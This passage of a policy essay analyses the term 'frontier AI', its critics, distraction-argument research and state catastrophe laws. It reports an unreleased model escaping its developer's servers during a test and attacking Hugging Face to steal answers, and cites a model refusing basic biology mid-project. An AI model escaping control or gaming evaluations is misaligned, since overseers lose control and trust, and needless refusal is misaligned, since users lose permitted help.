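Stilgoe's complaint that industry set the agenda does not depend on who coined the term. *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* (Stilgoe, 2023) had already made a similar argument that summer without using the word "frontier". Stilgoe compared the AI debate to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists working on genetic engineering drew up guidelines for their own research. Senator Ted Kennedy called their effort commendable but inadequate, because they were making public policy in private. Stilgoe wanted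 the AI summit to listen to the people whose lives and jobs the technology might disrupt.

The guest list supports his complaint. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that most of the civil society organisations in town for the summit met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley. Some critics saw the summit's narrow scope as a sign that powerful companies had taken over the subject of AI safety. In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, civil society groups objected that only a small subset of such groups had been invited, and argued that existing evidence of harm already justified mandatory transparency and testing.

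According to CSIS, government officials gave another reason for the narrow scope, which was that international forums such as the G7 and the OECD either focused on other aspects of AI or included mainly advanced economies. They wanted to discuss the most advanced models with a group that also included countries such as China, Kenya and Indonesia. In an article for PoliticsHome, the government wrote that it could not let AI companies "mark their own homework", and presented the taskforce as a way for the state to gain the skills to evaluate their models.

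Both accounts can be partly true. Ministers may have wanted independent tests and still have relied heavily on the companies for access and advice. The government speaker at Chatham House said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share their models with the taskforce for safety research. Because this access was voluntary, the companies could have influenced the taskforce's work even if they had no say in its name.

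## What the word does to the debate

A name can influence a debate even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Some critics, including Helfrich (2024) in *The harms of terminology*, argue that "frontier AI" has such bad effects that people should stop using it. At least some of those who still use the term know of this objection. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* mentions Helfrich's criticism right after defining frontier models in much the same way as the Seoul commitments.

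Ravindran and colleagues summarise one such critique without saying who made it. According to this critique, frontier AI is hypothetical, and the term shifts attention from the real harms AI already causes to imagined doomsdays.

The complaint that the term "frontier AI" diverts attention from other problems could hold whether the models it names are real or hypothetical.

### Two readings of the metaphor

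In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that Americans have long used the idea of a frontier to excuse taking what they wanted. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner credited the western frontier with making settlers self-reliant and shaping American government. Since the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick have described the frontier idea as white settlers' justification for subjugating other people. Sanders and Schneier fear that the word "frontier" will similarly give AI companies a "permission structure" for exploitation.

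The essay compares AI companies to miners in the California gold rush, who trespassed on public land. The authorities let the miners claim the minerals and even use the water. AI companies have likewise trained models on copyrighted material without waiting for courts to decide whether they could. The essay also mentions that OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of it describing murder and child abuse, and that self-driving car companies tried to avoid getting permits.

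These are serious complaints, but the companies didn't need the word "frontier" to behave this way. Uber and Airbnb, which the essay also cites, ignored local taxi and hotel rules without anyone calling them frontier companies. OpenAI collected the data for ChatGPT before governments adopted "frontier AI" as a category. The gold rush may describe AI companies' behavior well, but the essay doesn't show that they would have behaved better under another name.

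*Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) objects from the opposite side. Stephanie Wakefield, a geographer, thinks that AI companies and governments turned a word for open exploration into a word for danger. She compares this to climate politics, in which the scientist Johan Rockström proposed planetary boundaries around a "safe operating space for humanity" and likened crossing them to standing at the edge of Victoria Falls. Wakefield replies that people travel from all over the world to stand there, that new art and technology come from such places, and that guardrails can prevent them from appearing. One of her examples is Anthropic's Fable model refusing to discuss basic biology in the middle of a project.

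Wakefield overstates how far the meaning has changed. She writes that a frontier model must now be dangerous, but she has just quoted the Frontier Model Forum's test, which a harmless model can pass by doing well on ordinary benchmarks. The state frontier laws require reports and safety plans, but they do not list topics that a model must refuse to discuss. If Fable is too cautious about biology, Anthropic can change that without legislative approval.

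Both essays use Turner's account of the West. Sanders and Schneier take "frontier" to imply a licence to ignore the law and want stronger regulation, while Wakefield thinks regulators have made the word a pretext for control and wants more freedom to experiment. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, associates "frontier" with danger and uncertainty, but also with opportunity and perhaps a wild space with little oversight.

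If readers take such different lessons from the word, it's unlikely to push the law consistently in one direction. It could still affect the debate in other ways, for instance by giving each side a convenient image for what it already believes. Testing this would require comparing people who hear "frontier AI" with similar people who hear another name. The Institute for Law & AI describes a 2011 study that made this kind of comparison for crime. People who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures. Even in the virus group, a majority preferred law and order. Neither Sanders and Schneier nor Wakefield has comparable evidence about "frontier".

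The EU's AI Act allows a rough comparison because it regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier AI". Maldonado reports that the EU's code of practice still narrows systemic risk to four subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These closely resemble the dangers that Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023. Biden's order had a similar list under the name "dual-use foundation model". Their drafters could all read the same research, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the word "frontier", but it does show that officials can focus on catastrophic risks without using it.

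The metaphor may have more influence on what countries try to build. Ravindran and colleagues, who write about AI policy for India, complain that the country's debate swings between copying the expensive programmes of the United States and China and depending on foreign systems. They prefer to talk about the Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between a model's performance and the computing power it uses. A small model that gives adequate medical or farming advice at low cost can be on that frontier, and so can the largest model in the world. This definition would be useless in a law about catastrophic risk, but it shows that "frontier" doesn't have to mean the biggest model.

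Ball also offers a reasonable defence of the metaphor. He argues that society is likely to be least prepared at the frontier, so it should build its safeguards there. He adds that only a few firms develop such systems, so a government can keep track of them without first hiring many new officials. On this reading, "frontier" means unfamiliar territory, not conquest. The word then describes a new, untested model well, but it is a poor fit for a dangerous model that is behind the leaders, such as GLM-5.3.

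### Attention to present harms

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue against doomsday talk in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They list wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar *Nature* editorial from that year, which concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Critics worry that the more time people spend discussing them, the less they will do about the harms Hanna and Bender list.

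Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024; 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May; and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

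Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. If existential-risk stories distract people, those who read them should give lower ratings to immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The table shows how these readers' ratings differed from the control group's. The P values include a correction for the many comparisons, and researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only if the value is below 0.05.

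| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
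| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the third experiment's result, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely.

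This is good evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. It is weaker evidence about the term "frontier AI", because Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, not the name for the technology. They also measured opinions right after people read the headlines. A participant can give every harm a high rating, but a legislature has limited staff and hearing days. The experiments did not measure how lawmakers, regulators or editors divide their time.

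Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look more closely at politics. They reconstruct the distraction argument from critics' articles and find four effects that talk of existential risk supposedly has:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
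- It helps companies keep public discussion on future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the rise better than talk of existential risk does. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but tobacco and energy executives dominated the debates about their own industries by playing risks down. They also note that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about the largest models.

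They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to reduce existential risk, so a developer could have to choose between the two goals.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. That doesn't discredit the analysis, but some of its evidence is weak. The example of Newsom's veto is less convincing now, since California enacted SB 53 a year later. The paper also relies on signs that interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew, but both might have grown faster without the debate about extinction. It concedes that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, but calls this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over habitat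 loss. That may justify the agenda, but it doesn't show that present harms still got the attention they deserved.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues think talk about frontier AI crowded out the questions of who controls the technology, who decides when and where to deploy it, and who benefits. Politicians in 2023 described frontier AI as a turning point for humanity, yet their initiatives produced mostly voluntary commitments and institutes with few powers. Much of the discussion at Bletchley was about unexpected capabilities and how to test for them. A survey that asks people to rate harms cannot detect this kind of distraction, because power over AI isn't on the list of harms.

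### Catastrophe laws and discrimination laws

The state frontier laws do leave out most of the harms on Hanna and Bender's list. Maldonado explains that the laws define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage and were not designed to protect privacy or civil rights. If an employer's software unfairly rejects older applicants, the laws don't help those applicants, even if the software runs on the largest model.

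Two of the three states with frontier laws, Illinois and California, also regulate the harms that the term supposedly hides. Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act, and California has rules on automated decision-making. Colorado, which has no frontier law, also has a statute on the subject. Illinois and California might have acted sooner or more forcefully if they had not also been working on frontier bills. To test this, a researcher could count hearings, staff and enforcement spending on each subject before and after 2023, and compare these states with others that never considered a frontier bill. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Swoboda and colleagues did this.

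Keeping the two kinds of law separate makes sense because a frontier law would not cover most programs that screen job applicants. Such a program can discriminate even if its developer trained it with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

Legislators could also write a frontier law that covers more than catastrophes. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which argues for frontier regulation, counts discriminatory outputs, deepfake pornography and election propaganda among the risks that frontier systems already pose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the report by Qiao and colleagues, examines effects on individuals and society as well as on safety and security. It states that it leaves out military uses, which it calls an important part of the subject. The limits of the American laws come from their definitions of catastrophic risk, which legislators could change while keeping the word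 "frontier".

### How much is still speculative

In October 2023, Stilgoe called the risks on the Bletchley agenda "mostly imaginary". Anderljung and colleagues, who were among those he was criticising, had given this view some support that summer when they wrote that no foundation model in use had capabilities as dangerous as those they feared. By December 2026, some of their four examples of such capabilities had become less hypothetical than others.

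| Danger described in 2023 | What has happened | What is still a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | A novice building such a weapon with a model's help |
| Tailored disinformation | Authoritarian governments have used AI to write election propaganda | Campaigns persuasive enough to do severe harm with little human instruction |
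| Cyberattacks | Models have found unknown vulnerabilities and built working exploits, and attackers use AI agents more often | A catastrophic attack of a kind that was impossible before |
| Evading human control | A model broke out of its developer's servers during a test | A model that people cannot stop |

The evidence is strongest for hacking, where the harm has spread beyond laboratory tests. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and November. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around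 the world.

However, the British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Such attacks fall short of the unprecedented capability in the 2023 paper's example. But cheaper attacks may still add significantly to the risk, because many more people can afford them.

AI-assisted hacking also complicates the distraction argument, which depends on a distinction between present harms and frontier risks. A hospital that loses its patients' records to someone using an AI agent has suffered a present harm from a danger that critics in 2023 could have called speculative.

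The example of a model evading control comes from Wakefield, who thinks the fear of AI is exaggerated. In July 2026, she writes, an unreleased OpenAI model taking an internal cybersecurity test hacked its way out of the company's secure servers and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Employees of every major AI laboratory signed an open letter asking for time to deal with emerging risks. Wakefield sees this reaction as panic and compares stories about rogue models to predictions of a submerged Miami. The comparison works for stories about models attacking hospitals, but not for the Hugging Face incident, which had already happened. That incident was still far from a catastrophe, since the model was after test answers.

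For biological weapons, the evidence is mainly what developers have been unable to rule out. A pandemic started with a chatbot's help can still fairly be called speculative, but the word is less fair to the claim that current models might give a novice useful help, because developers have tested for this and added safeguards in response.

People on both sides often treat catastrophe and extinction as the same thing. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics and defenders use "catastrophic", "existential" and "long-term" almost interchangeably, though they themselves reserve "existential" for human extinction. The state laws apply to far smaller disasters, so someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity's survival can still support them. Doubts about extinction are a stronger objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose definition of superintelligence includes systems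 capable of disempowering humanity.

Any law that tries to prevent a disaster relies on some forecast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) sensibly suggests considering only futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about today's AI and society. More and cheaper hacking clearly qualifies, and a model that helps a novice with some of the steps toward a weapon probably does too. The behavior of a system far more intelligent than any human is much harder to predict, so a law based on a detailed prediction of it deserves more suspicion.

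### Other names

Lawmakers who dislike "frontier AI" could use "general-purpose AI" or "advanced AI", both of which appear in editions of the International AI Safety Report. Either name would satisfy people who object mainly to the metaphor. The term would no longer remind Sanders and Schneier of the gold rush, and Wakefield could keep "frontier" for exploration. But they would still disagree with Wakefield about how strictly to regulate AI, and the corporate behaviour that worries them would remain.

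"General-purpose AI" would also make it easier to distinguish the most advanced models from the most dangerous ones, because the name implies neither. A court that went by ordinary usage would have no reason to think it covered only the best models. But the term covers too many models. A weak chatbot that writes poems and summarises emails is a general-purpose model, which is why the EU's Act adds the words "with systemic risk" and a test for what they mean. That test compares models with the most advanced ones, so the definition has the same ambiguity that the name avoids. The name also excludes dangerous narrow models.

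"Advanced AI" could include narrow models, but it is even vaguer than "frontier AI". It still depends on a comparison with other models, and it sets no limit on how far behind the leaders a model can be and still count as advanced. Neither term would end the procedural loop or keep a compute threshold up to date, and legislators would still have to decide which firms to cover.

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends choosing a term for each purpose and says the field can use several without harm. It describes "frontier AI" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, provided that people don't forget about less advanced ones. The term would suit a law that only requires the leading developers to report what their newest models can do. A law meant to control models like GLM-5.3 should use a different term, and it would have to specify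 the dangerous abilities it covers, because neither "general-purpose" nor "advanced" refers to abilities such as hacking.
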